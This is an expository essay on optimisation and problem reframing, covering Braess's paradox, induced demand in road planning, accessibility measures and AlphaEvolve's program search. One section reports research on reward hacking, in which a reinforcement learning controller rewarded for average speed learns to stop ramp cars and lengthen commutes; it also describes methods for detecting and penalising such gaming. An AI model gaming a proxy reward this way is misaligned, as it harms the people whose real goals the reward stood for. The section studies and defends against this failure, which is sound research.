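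A state like this is an *equilibrium*, which Zverovich and Avineri (2012) define in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* as one where all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. The *price of anarchy* measures how much longer total travel time is because drivers don't coordinate. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) use the standard definition in *D3C*, which divides the total travel time at the worst equilibrium by the lowest total that any assignment of drivers to routes could achieve.

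Before the new road opens, the price of anarchy is 1, because no assignment of drivers to routes gives an average below 65 minutes. Once it opens, a planner who could assign every driver a route would get the lowest possible average, 64.7 minutes, by sending 500 drivers down the new road and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Drivers choosing for themselves take 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Closing the road brings the average to within 20 seconds of that minimum without anyone assigning routes.

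### What an optimiser would need to find the closure

The planning authority could give an optimiser the network with the shortcut in place and tell it to minimise average travel time. If the optimiser can only add or widen roads, closing the shortcut is outside its search space. It might propose doubling the capacity of the road from Start to A, so that this road takes T/200 minutes. All the drivers would still use the shortcut, and the journey would fall from 80 minutes to 60. This would look like a success, but the authority could not tell from it that closing the shortcut gives 65 minutes with no construction, or that closing it after the widening gives 58.3.

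If the optimiser can also remove roads, closing one is among the options it can test. The network has five roads, so there are 32 combinations of open and closed roads. A program can score them all almost instantly and find that closing the shortcut works without any explanation of why.

The evaluator matters as much as the search space. To score a closure correctly, it must calculate the new equilibrium, meaning the routes drivers will choose once the network has changed. An evaluator based on perfectly coordinated drivers would give the open network 64.7 minutes and the closed one 65, so the optimiser would keep the road. With perfect coordination, no closure can help, because a planner could always get the same result by telling drivers not to use the road. The engineers therefore supplied the idea that congestion comes from uncoordinated choices when they built the equilibrium calculation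 into the evaluator.

Whether closing a road reframes the problem depends on which formulation came first. If an engineer starts with an optimiser that can only build roads and then lets it close them, the engineer has reframed the problem by changing the search space. If the optimiser could close roads from the start, it has found, at most, an unforeseen option. The objective is average travel time in both cases. A person who has understood the example also has a reason to suspect the same trouble in other networks, whereas the optimiser has to search each new network from scratch.

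### Removing routes in Maryland

Real networks are too large for a program to try every combination of roads, because each extra road doubles the number of combinations. Burov, Kizilkale and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Braess Routes*, note that finding the best subnetwork is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They used a greedy algorithm instead, which repeatedly makes the best single change available.

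The algorithm first calculates the equilibrium. It uses a known mathematical result: if Φᵢ(z) is the delay on road i when z cars use it, the equilibrium is the pattern of traffic that minimises

Σᵢ ∫₀^zᵢ Φᵢ(u) du

where zᵢ is the traffic on road i. From this it obtains the total delay, Y. It then deletes one route on a trial basis, solves the problem again to get a new total, Y_new, and gives the route the value V = Y_new − Y. A negative value means that drivers as a whole do better without the route, which makes it a "Braess route". The algorithm removes the route with the most negative value and repeats the procedure until no negative values remain. Every pair of origin and destination must keep at least one route.

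Burov and colleagues deliberately removed routes rather than roads. They planned for a navigation service to stop suggesting a route while the streets along it stayed open, so that through traffic would leave a residential street but its residents could still drive there. Closing roads could not achieve this. The researchers, not the algorithm, made this change to the search space.

The method was tested on a model of the roads around North Bethesda in Montgomery County, Maryland, with 12 pairs of origins and destinations and 38 routes. With 500 vehicles, the algorithm found nothing to remove. The calculated delay fell by 3.2% with 1,600 vehicles, 11.8% with 2,600 and 8.1% with 3,300. Delay also fell in a separate traffic simulator in every case where the algorithm had predicted a reduction.

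These figures describe an altered version of Montgomery County's road network. Burov and colleagues added links to the real network so that they could test more routes, and extra links are what causes the paradox. They also generated the traffic data in the simulator and kept demand low enough that queues never backed up into the previous road. They acknowledge that, in practice, drivers who dislike having fewer options might switch to another navigation service.

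Their results showed no gain in light traffic and a smaller gain in the heaviest traffic than in traffic just below that level. Braess's example has the same pattern. With n drivers and the new road closed, everyone needs 45 + n/200 minutes. With it open, everyone needs n/50 minutes, as long as n is no more than 4,500. For 1,000 drivers, the new road cuts the trip from 50 minutes to 20. Above 3,000 drivers, it makes the trip longer. The harm is greatest with 4,500 drivers, when the trip takes 90 minutes instead of 67.5. This increase, a factor of 4/3, is the largest a new road can cause when travel times rise linearly with traffic. Above 4,500 drivers the harm shrinks, and with 9,000 or more nobody uses the new road.

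Zverovich and Avineri conclude that the paradox is widespread, citing two theoretical results. Steinberg and Zangwill showed that, under what they considered reasonable assumptions, a new route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that almost every large network in a natural random model contains a set of roads whose removal would shorten journeys. Their theorem is weaker evidence about cities, because it requires a suitable amount of traffic and city roads are not placed at random. Actual closures are difficult to interpret too. Congestion eased when New York closed 42nd Street in 1990, but a closure can change how many people drive that day, and Braess's model holds that number fixed.

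### Learning to leave the road empty

Several research groups have trained systems to avoid the paradox with the new road still open. Most used a smaller version of the network with six vehicles. A narrow road takes 10x minutes when x vehicles use it, a wide road takes 50 + x, and the new link takes 10 + x. Without the link, three vehicles take each route and each trip takes 83 minutes. With the link, two vehicles take each of the three possible routes and each trip takes 92. Starting from the 83-minute arrangement, a single driver who switches to the link arrives in 81 minutes, so drivers have a reason to start switching.

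The early work concerned packets of data on computer networks, where Braess' paradox also occurs. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, compared two kinds of router. The first sent each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet at that moment, which led to the paradox. The second pursued goals that the researchers had derived from the cost to the whole network. In the networks they tested, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with the first kind, even though it had exact information about costs and the second had only estimates. The first kind did worse because it minimised the cost to each packet separately rather than the cost to the whole network.

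In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025) describe routers that learn from a single shared reward, the negative of the total trip time of all packets that arrive. The paper appeared online in 2025 but dates from around 2001, when its references end. Each router sees only its own packets and the shared reward, and has no map of the network, yet the routers learn to leave the link unused.

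Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment*, trained one central agent that recommends a route to each traveller in turn. Its reward for a recommendation is

−Σₑ ( cₑ(vₑ) + vₑ · cₑ′(vₑ) )

where the sum covers every road e on the route, vₑ is the number of vehicles on that road and cₑ(vₑ) is the time it takes. The slope cₑ′ tells how much one more vehicle slows each of the others down, so the second term is the delay that the traveller causes to everyone else.

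With Braess's original numbers, this term changes which route the agent favours. When all 4,000 drivers take the shortcut, each spends 40 minutes on a narrow road and delays every other car there by a hundredth of a minute, which adds up to another 40 minutes. A driver on the shortcut uses both narrow roads and so adds 160 minutes to the group's total travel time, while a driver on one of the old routes adds 80 + 45 = 125. The shortcut is still five minutes faster for the individual driver, but an agent with this reward will start sending people to the old routes.

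D3C works differently, because its agents begin by pursuing their own interests and adjust what they minimise. Gemp and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used a four-driver version of the original network in which the journey again takes 65 minutes without the new road and 80 with it. Each driver is a learning agent, and fⱼ is driver j's commute time. Agent i minimises the mixture

fᵢᴬ = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ fⱼ

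where Aⱼᵢ is the share of driver j's commute time that counts towards agent i's loss. The shares of each driver's time add up to 1, so mixing never alters the total. At the start, 99% of each driver's time counts towards that driver's own loss. Each agent then adjusts how its own time is shared out, keeping the shares as they are while its loss is falling and changing them when it rises. Gemp and colleagues derived this rule from an upper bound on the price of anarchy that agents can estimate as they learn.

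| Learning system | What it is rewarded for | Result with the new road open | Selfish equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumer and Wolpert's routers | Goals derived from the cost to the whole network | Paradox avoided almost every time | 92 |
| Tao and colleagues' routers | Low total trip time for all packets | About 83 | 92 |
| Wang and colleagues' central agent | Low travel time, counting delay to others | 83 minutes | 92 minutes |
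| D3C drivers | Own commute at first, then a learned mixture | Close to 65 minutes | 80 minutes |

Every system except D3C had a reward that counted harm to others from the start of training. The designers had already reframed the problem from each vehicle's own travel time to everyone's, leaving the systems to discover which routes served that goal. This is still a real discovery for routers without a map. But Gemp and colleagues also trained ordinary learners that minimised only their own commute, and these settled at 80 minutes, so learning by itself does not resolve the paradox.

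D3C comes closest to a system changing its own objective, since an agent that began by minimising its own commute ends up minimising a mixture of several drivers' commutes. As with the landlord who scores lower-level targets by lease renewals, the higher-level objective stays fixed, in this case total commute time. The rule for changing the agents' individual objectives comes from a formula for the damage that uncoordinated choices do. The researchers diagnosed the problem, and the agents worked out how far to compromise. On 1,000 randomly drawn networks that exhibited the paradox, D3C drivers had shorter commutes on average than drivers who could not share losses.

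Leaving the road open also depends on travellers cooperating, while closing it does not. Wang and colleagues assume that every traveller follows the recommendation, although any one of the six could save two minutes by ignoring it.

### The blocked ramp

Restricting access to a road can also raise a score while making traffic worse. The standard example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which simulates a motorway with a ramp from which cars join. Most of the cars follow a model of human driving, going as fast as they can and braking when they get too close to the car in front. A reinforcement learning agent controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets the acceleration of each car it controls.

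The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration. They called the score for this combination the *true reward* and used it only to judge the finished controllers. During training, the agent received a *proxy reward*, which replaced commute time with the cars' average speed. The two measures seem interchangeable because faster traffic normally shortens commutes.

They then varied the size of the controllers' neural networks. Controllers with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the motorway a little. Controllers with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The cars on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose. But average commute time also rose sharply, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

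An example with invented numbers shows how average speed and average travel time can both rise. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, so the average still rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But the car's travel time keeps growing, and the average travel time rises too once its delay exceeds the 190 seconds that the others save in total.

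Pan and colleagues call the sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. A designer who tested a series of small controllers would have seen only sensible merging and had little warning of what a larger one would do. This result supports Krakovna and colleagues' view that stronger algorithms are better at finding loopholes more clearly than the Lego brick example does, because the larger networks earned more of the reward they were trained on.

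The experiment does not show why size made the difference. Stopping a car is a simple manoeuvre, so the small networks may have been able to produce it but not learned it in training. Either way, the acceleration setting had allowed a full stop from the beginning, so the agent found an unforeseen option without changing the formulation of its problem.

A faulty reward does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues tried nine of them across four simulated environments, and five lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulations, penalising acceleration too lightly did no harm, but measuring speed only near the merge did.

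They also tested whether a program could detect the bad controllers without seeing the true reward, by comparing their actions with those of a small controller that people had checked. For the merge with average speed as its reward, differing from the checked controller was a weak sign of gaming. Three detectors ranked a bad controller as more suspicious than a good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

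### Later work on the merge

The controllers of 2022 were small by current standards, but researchers still use the simulation. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reproduced the effect and used it to define gaming more precisely. They start from a *base policy*, which for the merge is a model of how people drive. Average speed counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Optimising that proxy counts as gaming if it gives a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

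Under human-like driving, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. Once an agent optimised for speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. Pan and colleagues had reported a negative correlation between the speed objective and the goal of short commutes, the only negative correlation among their environments. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation on controllers at an early and a late stage of training, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it on simulated human driving. Whether speed is a good stand-in for commute time depends on how the cars are driven, and a designer who had only watched people drive would have had good reason to trust it.

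Laidlaw and colleagues reduce gaming by penalising a controller for straying from the base policy. The controller maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where J(π, R̃) is the proxy reward that policy π earns and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The χ² term compares how often the controller and the base policy meet each combination of situation and action, and it grows quickly when the controller does things the base policy rarely does. With this penalty, the merge controller improved on human-like driving by the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the controller against the worst reward that is still consistent with the assumed correlation. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments, the merge among them.

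Both methods treat unfamiliar behaviour as a danger, so they can also penalise improvements, as Braess's network shows. Suppose the base policy is the behaviour of selfish drivers while the new road is open. All 4,000 use the shortcut and the wide roads are empty. Any assignment that sends a driver back to a wide road does something the base policy never does, so the penalty is infinite. Real drivers are more varied, so the penalty would be large but finite. Even then, a safeguard strong enough to prevent the ramp from being blocked could also have kept drivers on the shortcut.

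### One restriction, two measures

Closing the shortcut and blocking the ramp are similar actions, since each keeps cars off a stretch of road so that traffic elsewhere moves faster. They differ in their effect on total travel time. By that measure, closing the shortcut is a discovery, because it saves every driver 15 minutes, and blocking the ramp is a failure. An optimiser that could delete roads but was scored on average speed might well delete the ramp, and it would be searching just as competently as the one that closed the shortcut.

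Total travel time also doesn't measure how delays are shared among drivers. In the best assignment for Braess's network, which averages 64.7 minutes, 500 drivers use the shortcut and arrive in 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5. Compared with closing the road, this saves 19 seconds on average but makes those 3,500 drivers two and a half minutes slower. An optimiser that controlled every car and minimised average travel time would choose this assignment. Whether the planners would call it an improvement depends on whether they wanted a low average or a fair distribution, which the objective doesn't specify.

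## Transport planning: from reducing congestion to improving access

The calculations for Braess's network all assumed a fixed number of drivers. On a real road, that number depends partly on how long the journey takes, so a wider road can attract traffic that would not otherwise exist. Transport planners call this *induced demand*. British officials described it in the 1930s, yet for years they left it out of the calculations used to justify new roads. Including it changes the estimated time a road saves. Some planners went further and asked whether faster traffic was the right objective.

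### From a forecast of trips to a new road

The standard travel model has four stages, and its main features date from the 1960s. *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (Goodwin, 2026), a paper for the UK Department for Transport, describes how the stages fit together. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and end in each zone of a city, from data such as income and car ownership. Distribution matches the starts to the ends, producing a table of trips between every pair of zones, called the trip matrix. Mode split divides the trips between cars and public transport. Assignment then places the car trips on particular roads, moving them between routes until no driver could gain by switching.

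To appraise a proposed road, planners run the model for a future year with and without it. They convert the difference in travel time into money and count it as a benefit of building the road. If incomes and car ownership are rising, the model predicts more trips and slower traffic on existing roads, so extra capacity appears to save a great deal of time. Critics called this approach "predict and provide".

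Planners often use the same trip matrix in both runs. *Assessing induced road traffic demand in New Zealand* (Byett, Laird and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model with a fixed matrix can show drivers changing route and, if it includes public transport, people switching between bus and car. Such a model cannot show someone taking a job further away, shopping twice a week instead of once, or moving to a suburb that the road has brought closer. An optimiser could compare thousands of road designs with this model and never find induced demand, because the model scores every design with the same trips.

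Byett and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a toy matrix of 300 daily return trips. In the most common variable matrix, people can choose new destinations but the total stays at 300. The total rises to 310 if people can also travel more often, and to 340 if households can also move into the area. Household moves are the hardest of these changes to model and the most disputed.

### Time savings with fixed and variable trips

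Suppose a road carries 10,000 trips a day, and each trip takes 10 + V/500 minutes, where V is the number of trips per day. Each trip then takes 30 minutes. Widening the road to double its capacity changes the time to 10 + V/1,000 minutes. If the number of trips stays the same, each trip now takes 20 minutes.

To let trips respond, the model needs an *elasticity*, the percentage change in traffic for each 1% change in travel time. Goodwin's own estimate from 1996, which Byett and colleagues report, drew on evidence to a British government committee. He put the figure at roughly −0.5 soon after a road opens, rising to as much as −1.0 once people have had years to adjust. With elasticity e, the number of trips is

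V = 10,000 × (t/30)^e

where t is the new travel time. Because t also depends on V, the two equations have to hold together.

| Case | Trips a day | Minutes per trip | Total minutes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 |
| After, with fixed trips | 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 |
| After, elasticity −0.5 | 11,750 | 21.7 | 255,000 |
| After, elasticity −1.0 | 13,030 | 23 | 300,000 |

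In the last row, people spend as much total time on the road as they did before the widening. They make more trips, which are presumably worth something to them, but a planner who promised to cut total travel time by a third would have been wrong.

The widening still makes each of the original 10,000 trips 7 minutes shorter. The keenest new travellers gain almost the full 7 minutes and the least keen gain almost nothing, so economists credit new trips with half the saving on average. The 3,030 new trips therefore gain about 10,500 minutes, but they also slow each original trip from 20 minutes to 23, which adds about 30,000 minutes of travel. The daily benefit is roughly 80,000 minutes, compared with 100,000 under the fixed matrix.

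A one-fifth fall in a road's benefit can overturn a decision once construction costs are included. If building the road costs the equivalent of 70,000 minutes a day, that fall cuts its net benefit by two thirds, from 30,000 minutes a day to about 10,000.

A fixed matrix also exaggerates how bad congestion would get without the wider road. Suppose rising incomes would add 20% to traffic at today's travel times. With fixed trips, the journey takes 34 minutes on the old road and 22 on the wider one, a saving of 12 minutes. With an elasticity of −1.0, congestion on the old road discourages some of the growth, so the journey takes 32.3 minutes there and 24.6 on the wider road, a saving of only 7.7 minutes. Goodwin stresses both errors because both strengthen the case for building.

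### What the British and New Zealand reviews found

Officials had good evidence of induced demand long before they modelled it. A 1938 survey for the Ministry of Transport reported that when the Great West Road out of London opened in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, where traffic did not fall. By 1968 the ministry was advising its planners that large schemes often generated 5% to 25% more traffic than the normal forecast. Then, in the late 1970s, it decided that new capacity made no material difference to traffic volumes except in a few special cases such as estuary crossings. Goodwin has not found the reasons stated at the time. He mentions two suggestions, that treating trips as fixed made modelling simpler and that it strengthened the case for roads the ministry considered essential.

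In 1994 the government's advisory committee on trunk roads (SACTRA) concluded that induced traffic was real and that ignoring it could seriously distort an appraisal. Goodwin was a member, so his 2026 paper is partly a defence of his own earlier work, although he also withdraws some of the committee's theory. British practice still treats the number of van and lorry trips as fixed, which he considers untenable.

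Later reviews agree that induced demand exists but differ widely on its size. Byett and colleagues collected estimates of how much traffic grows when road capacity increases. The figures below restate some of these estimates for a 10% increase in capacity.

| Place | Approximate growth in traffic |
|---|---|
| US states, rural roads | 0.9% |
| Netherlands, all roads | 2% |
| US states, all roads | 2.4% |
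| European cities with road tolls | 3% |
| Budapest, Danube crossings | 5% |
| US metropolitan areas | 10% |
| Japanese metropolitan areas | 12% to 13% |
| European cities without road tolls | Up to 20% |

Part of the spread reflects real differences between places. Extra lanes induce traffic only if they make travel cheaper or quicker, so they add the most traffic on congested, toll-free roads with no good train alternative. When engineers widened a rural stretch of the M6 near Carlisle, drivers saved less than a minute, and five years later nobody could detect an effect on traffic. A new bridge to the Scottish island of Scalpay, which replaced a ferry, multiplied traffic by 13.

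Estimates of extra traffic also depend on the area a study covers. Some of a city's traffic growth comes from people and firms that moved there and would otherwise have driven elsewhere. Byett and colleagues calculate that such moves could account for up to half the extra traffic in the best-known American study, by Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner. Estimates for whole countries include less of this displacement, and they are lower.

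Neither New Zealand nor the UK has much evidence of its own to narrow the range of estimates. Byett and colleagues found little evidence from New Zealand, although they saw good reasons to think induced demand occurs there. A 2018 review for the UK Department for Transport found that estimates varied too widely to settle how much traffic new capacity induces on the country's main roads. RAND's summary of that work, *A review of induced travel demand*, notes that most of the evidence came from large metropolitan areas outside the UK.

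Britain could have had better evidence, because its highways agency has checked every major scheme opened since 2002. In 2019 the agency reported that traffic counts at 76% of 71 schemes showed drivers changing route and no other response. Goodwin objects that the agency compared the counts with the original forecasts, which were too high throughout the period. If planners predicted 12,000 vehicles and 12,000 came, the agency saw nothing unusual, even if similar roads nearby had reached only 10,500. Critics who compared the schemes with similar roads found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. The agency adopted that kind of comparison in 2024, but few of its published evaluations use it yet.

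### From the speed of traffic to access

Whether induced trips count against a project depends on the planners' objective. Bus and rail companies also induce trips when they improve a service, and Goodwin observes that they mostly welcome them. The extra passengers are going somewhere they want to go. A road planner whose objective is free-flowing traffic counts extra trips as a failure.

*Accessibility*, or access, is a measure of how easily people can reach the things they travel for. A simple version for zone i is

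Aᵢ = Σⱼ Oⱼ · 1[tᵢⱼ ≤ T]

where Oⱼ is the number of jobs, shops or clinics in zone j and tᵢⱼ is the time it takes to get there. The bracket equals 1 if that time is within a limit T, such as 30 minutes, and 0 otherwise. Walter Hansen proposed a related measure in *How Accessibility Shapes Land Use* (1959), in which nearby jobs count for more than distant ones.

A town with slow traffic can have better access to work than one with fast traffic. In a compact town where traffic moves at 20 kilometres an hour and jobs are 5 kilometres away, the commute takes 15 minutes. In a spread-out town where traffic moves at 60 kilometres an hour but jobs are 25 kilometres away, it takes 25 minutes. Making access the objective also enlarges the search space. A road can still improve access, but so can a clinic in a village or flats beside a station, even if no vehicle goes faster.

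California is a well-documented case of planners giving up traffic speed as their official measure. State law requires public agencies to assess a project's environmental effects before they approve it. For decades they judged its effect on transport mainly by *level of service*, which grades a road or junction from A, for free-flowing traffic, to F, for gridlock. In 2013 the legislature passed Senate Bill 743, which required the governor's planning office to find a replacement. The new measure had to promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, a mix of land uses and a transport network that did not depend on cars alone. The office chose *vehicle miles travelled*, the total distance that a project causes people to drive. The state adopted the rule at the end of 2018 and applied it statewide from July 2020.

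The old level-of-service grades had penalised building in places where people drive least. Suppose a block of flats in a busy city centre adds 500 car trips of 3 miles each and lowers a nearby junction's grade from D to E. An estate on open land adds 1,000 trips of 12 miles each, but they are spread over roads with spare capacity, so no grades change. Under level of service, the flats are the problem, and the usual remedy is to widen the junction. Measured by vehicle miles travelled, the estate has the larger effect, at 12,000 miles compared with 1,500 for the flats.

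Legislators and officials changed the objective, but only partly. Agencies kept some discretion over how to assess road-building projects, and cities could still use level of service in their own plans. The new measure also does not track access directly, because a town where residents cannot afford to go anywhere has few vehicle miles too.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber gave a general reason why planners keep having to restate their problems. They contrasted equations and chess problems, where the solver knows what would count as a solution, with the "wicked" problems of public policy, where the information a planner needs depends on the solutions the planner has in mind. Someone considering a wider road needs a forecast of vehicles, while someone considering a village clinic needs to know why people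 drive to town. Nobody could write out the whole problem in advance without already having thought of every solution, so Rittel and Webber saw stating the problem as most of the work.

Rittel and Webber's argument fits the move to access better than it fits induced demand. Whether a wider road attracts traffic is a question of fact, and planners who let travel demand change with road capacity in their models are correcting how they evaluate plans while still trying to save time. Traffic counts cannot show that access matters more than speed. Plenty of transport work is also tame by their standard, such as timing the lights at a junction once everyone agrees on the aim.

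### Optimisers with fairness and access as objectives

Researchers have begun to give optimisers these newer goals. Ganassoli, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints*, modelled commuting within Manhattan by self-driving taxi, subway, bicycle and foot. They solved the same model for two objectives. The first was the lowest total travel time. The second was the lowest "commute insufficiency", which counts only the minutes by which the average commute between two places exceeds a reasonable limit:

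ε = max(0, t − T)

The score is a weighted average of ε² over the population. Squaring makes long delays count heavily, so one commuter who is 10 minutes over the limit adds as much as 100 commuters who are 1 minute over.

| Objective | Average travel time | Commute insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total travel time | 14.26 minutes | 8.51 min² |
| Lowest commute insufficiency | 14.63 minutes | 6.69 min² |

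Insufficiency fell by 21% while the average commute grew by 22 seconds. The optimiser found the routes that achieved this, but the researchers had written both objectives, chosen the limit and decided to square the excess. They also added a small penalty on total travel time, because the second objective does not penalise extra minutes below the limit and the optimiser could otherwise have sent people with short commutes on needless detours.

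Ganassoli and colleagues traced most of the remaining insufficiency to the many residents who could not afford the faster options. The optimiser could not act on this because it took fares as given. The researchers themselves changed the fares and found that making public transport free brought insufficiency close to the level reached when all transport, including taxis, was free.

In *One Rule to Bring Them All*, Morozov, Kozliak and colleagues (2026) used a neural network combined with an evolutionary algorithm to design public transport routes. Such designs usually trade passengers' travel time against the operator's costs. On a standard test network of 15 stops, routes that favoured passengers cut the average trip to about 10.4 minutes but brought total running time across the routes to more than 350 minutes. The researchers added a third measure, based on the travel time between stops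 weighted by demand, and found that optimising for it avoided both extremes. The resulting networks were also better connected in the synthetic cities. But access stayed close to its original level, and the researchers call their results on real data ambiguous.

The measure multiplies the travel time between two stops by the share of demand on that route, which is awkward for a study of fair access. If nobody makes the journey today, the pair scores zero, the best possible value, however slow the bus is. But people may be staying at home because the bus is slow.

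Both studies also kept the fixed trip matrix. The Manhattan commuters come from census data and the bus passengers from a given table, and neither group travels more when the service improves. The researchers replaced the objective of conventional planning but kept one of its most criticised assumptions. Like a road-building model, their optimisers could not change that assumption.

### Could a language model propose the change?

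Language models at least have the vocabulary to question the objective they are given. *Generative AI in Transportation Planning* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys how planners use these and other generative systems. It lists ten kinds of task, including forecasting demand, simulating traffic, timing signals, predicting accident risk and analysing public opinion. In most of these tasks, someone else has already decided what to forecast or improve. Public engagement comes closest to setting goals, because a system that summarises what residents want may turn up an aim the planners had missed, though that aim would still come from the residents.

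In their survey, Da and colleagues claim that generative AI can go beyond the "predefined criteria" of traditional optimisation. Their examples are self-driving shuttles that feed public transport and infrastructure that withstands extreme weather. These may be good ideas, but a planner could score either one by travel time or cost, so they are at most unforeseen solutions to the same problem. Da and colleagues also warn that general-purpose models don't understand basic transport concepts and can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

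The literature on induced demand is large, public and decades old, so a model trained on public text has very probably learned from some of it. If asked to relieve a congested road, such a model may well warn that widening it will attract traffic and suggest measuring access instead. That would be useful to a planner who had not thought of it, but it would be weak evidence that the model had reframed the problem, because the model could be repeating standard advice regardless of whether it suited that road.

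A convincing experiment would have to distinguish a system that uses evidence about a particular road from one that recites a standard warning. Researchers could ask a system to minimise average delay on one corridor, without mentioning access or induced demand, and give it a folder of local data. In one version of the folder, traffic rose by 30% after an earlier widening while traffic on similar roads nearby stayed level, and a household survey shows that many residents cannot reach a clinic. In the other, traffic rose equally on all the roads and everyone can reach a clinic easily. Giving the same warning in both cases would show that the system is reciting, whereas proposing a different objective only in the first case, and citing the traffic counts and survey as reasons, would show that it used the local evidence.

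The system would also have to be allowed to propose something other than a road design, and a person would have to read its proposal. A program that scored answers by delay alone would discard a plan for a clinic, just as one that scored them by waiting time would discard the landlord's mirrors. Another version could move the problem to an invented setting with unfamiliar names, such as a warehouse where couriers take on more errands whenever the aisles get wider. A model that had only memorised the advice about roads would be less likely to give it there.

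## AlphaEvolve: searching for programs instead of mathematical objects

Mathematicians looking for the largest graph or the tightest packing of some kind usually agree on what to maximise, unlike transport planners, so their problems are a good place to study a change of representation while the objective stays fixed. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs that produce mathematical objects instead of searching for the objects directly.

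AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. In each round, it passes some of the better ones to a large language model, which rewrites them using any advice the user has put in the prompt. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program and scores it. The high-scoring programs join the population that the next round draws from. Most random changes to a program would break it, but a language model can change a program so that it still runs and keeps part of its original logic.

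An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, worked the same way on a smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a language model, and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs thousands of samples, and benefits from stronger models.

### Three searches for the same graph

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain the method with a puzzle about graphs. Given 50 points, the goal is to draw as many lines between pairs of them as possible without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines (a four-cycle).

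The obvious approach is to search over graphs. The search starts with a random graph, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps any change that improves the score, which is the number of lines minus a penalty for each triangle or four-cycle. With 1,225 possible lines, there are about 10³⁶⁹ graphs. The search will probably stop at a graph that no single change can improve, even though much better graphs exist.

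The best possible graph has 175 lines. To see why, suppose every point has d neighbours. Each neighbour has d − 1 further neighbours, and these must all be different points, because any overlap would create a triangle or a four-cycle. The graph therefore needs at least 1 + d + d(d − 1) = 1 + d² points. With 50 points, d can be at most 7, which gives 50 × 7/2 = 175 lines. A slightly longer argument covers graphs whose points have different numbers of neighbours.

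The Hoffman–Singleton graph reaches this maximum, and it has a very short description. Call half of the points P(h, j) and the other half Q(i, k), where each label runs from 0 to 4 and arithmetic wraps round at 5. Then join

- P(h, j) to P(h, j + 1)
- Q(i, k) to Q(i, k + 2)
- P(h, j) to Q(i, h·i + j), for every i.

The second search is over programs that print graphs. Suppose one of these programs has the first two rules right but uses h + i + j in the third. Its graph contains hundreds of four-cycles. Changing one character, the plus sign between h and i, to a multiplication sign corrects the graph and moves 105 of its 175 lines at once. A search over graphs would need 105 removals and 105 additions to do the same, and the score would give it little help in finding the right ones.

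Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching over programs favours simple, regular objects in this way. Many of the best objects have short descriptions, while a typical messy dead end may have no short description, so a search over short programs would rarely reach it. They offer this as a plausible explanation and do not test it on the 50-point graph. The graph is also famous, so a language model may already have learned the recipe.

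Prior knowledge clearly mattered in some of the experiments. The best function for the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classical result in analysis, is a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed it almost immediately, and the researchers attributed this to the language model recognising the inequality. An ordinary optimiser would have returned a list of heights approximating the curve, without giving its formula. In another experiment, the researchers hid the problem, which concerned the distribution of prime numbers, and said only that the score was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still arrived at the Möbius function, the standard tool for such problems, but its score of 0.938 was below the known 0.9926.

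The third search is over programs that themselves search for graphs. Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a line to a graph, so a system that gets only one graph from each call tries far fewer graphs than it could. In what Georgiev and colleagues call *search mode*, each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best graph it can, and it receives that graph's score. One call can then lead to millions of graphs. Each new program also starts from the best graph so far. Programs that explore widely tend to score best early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later.

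Search mode weakens the preference for simple objects, because a short search program can return an object with no short description. AlphaEvolve's best answer to one problem about functions was a step function with 50,000 steps, too irregular to plot clearly. It also found record packings of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon, but a mathematician who refined them was surprised that AlphaEvolve had not made the final arrangement fully symmetric.

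### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some had known solutions. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average.

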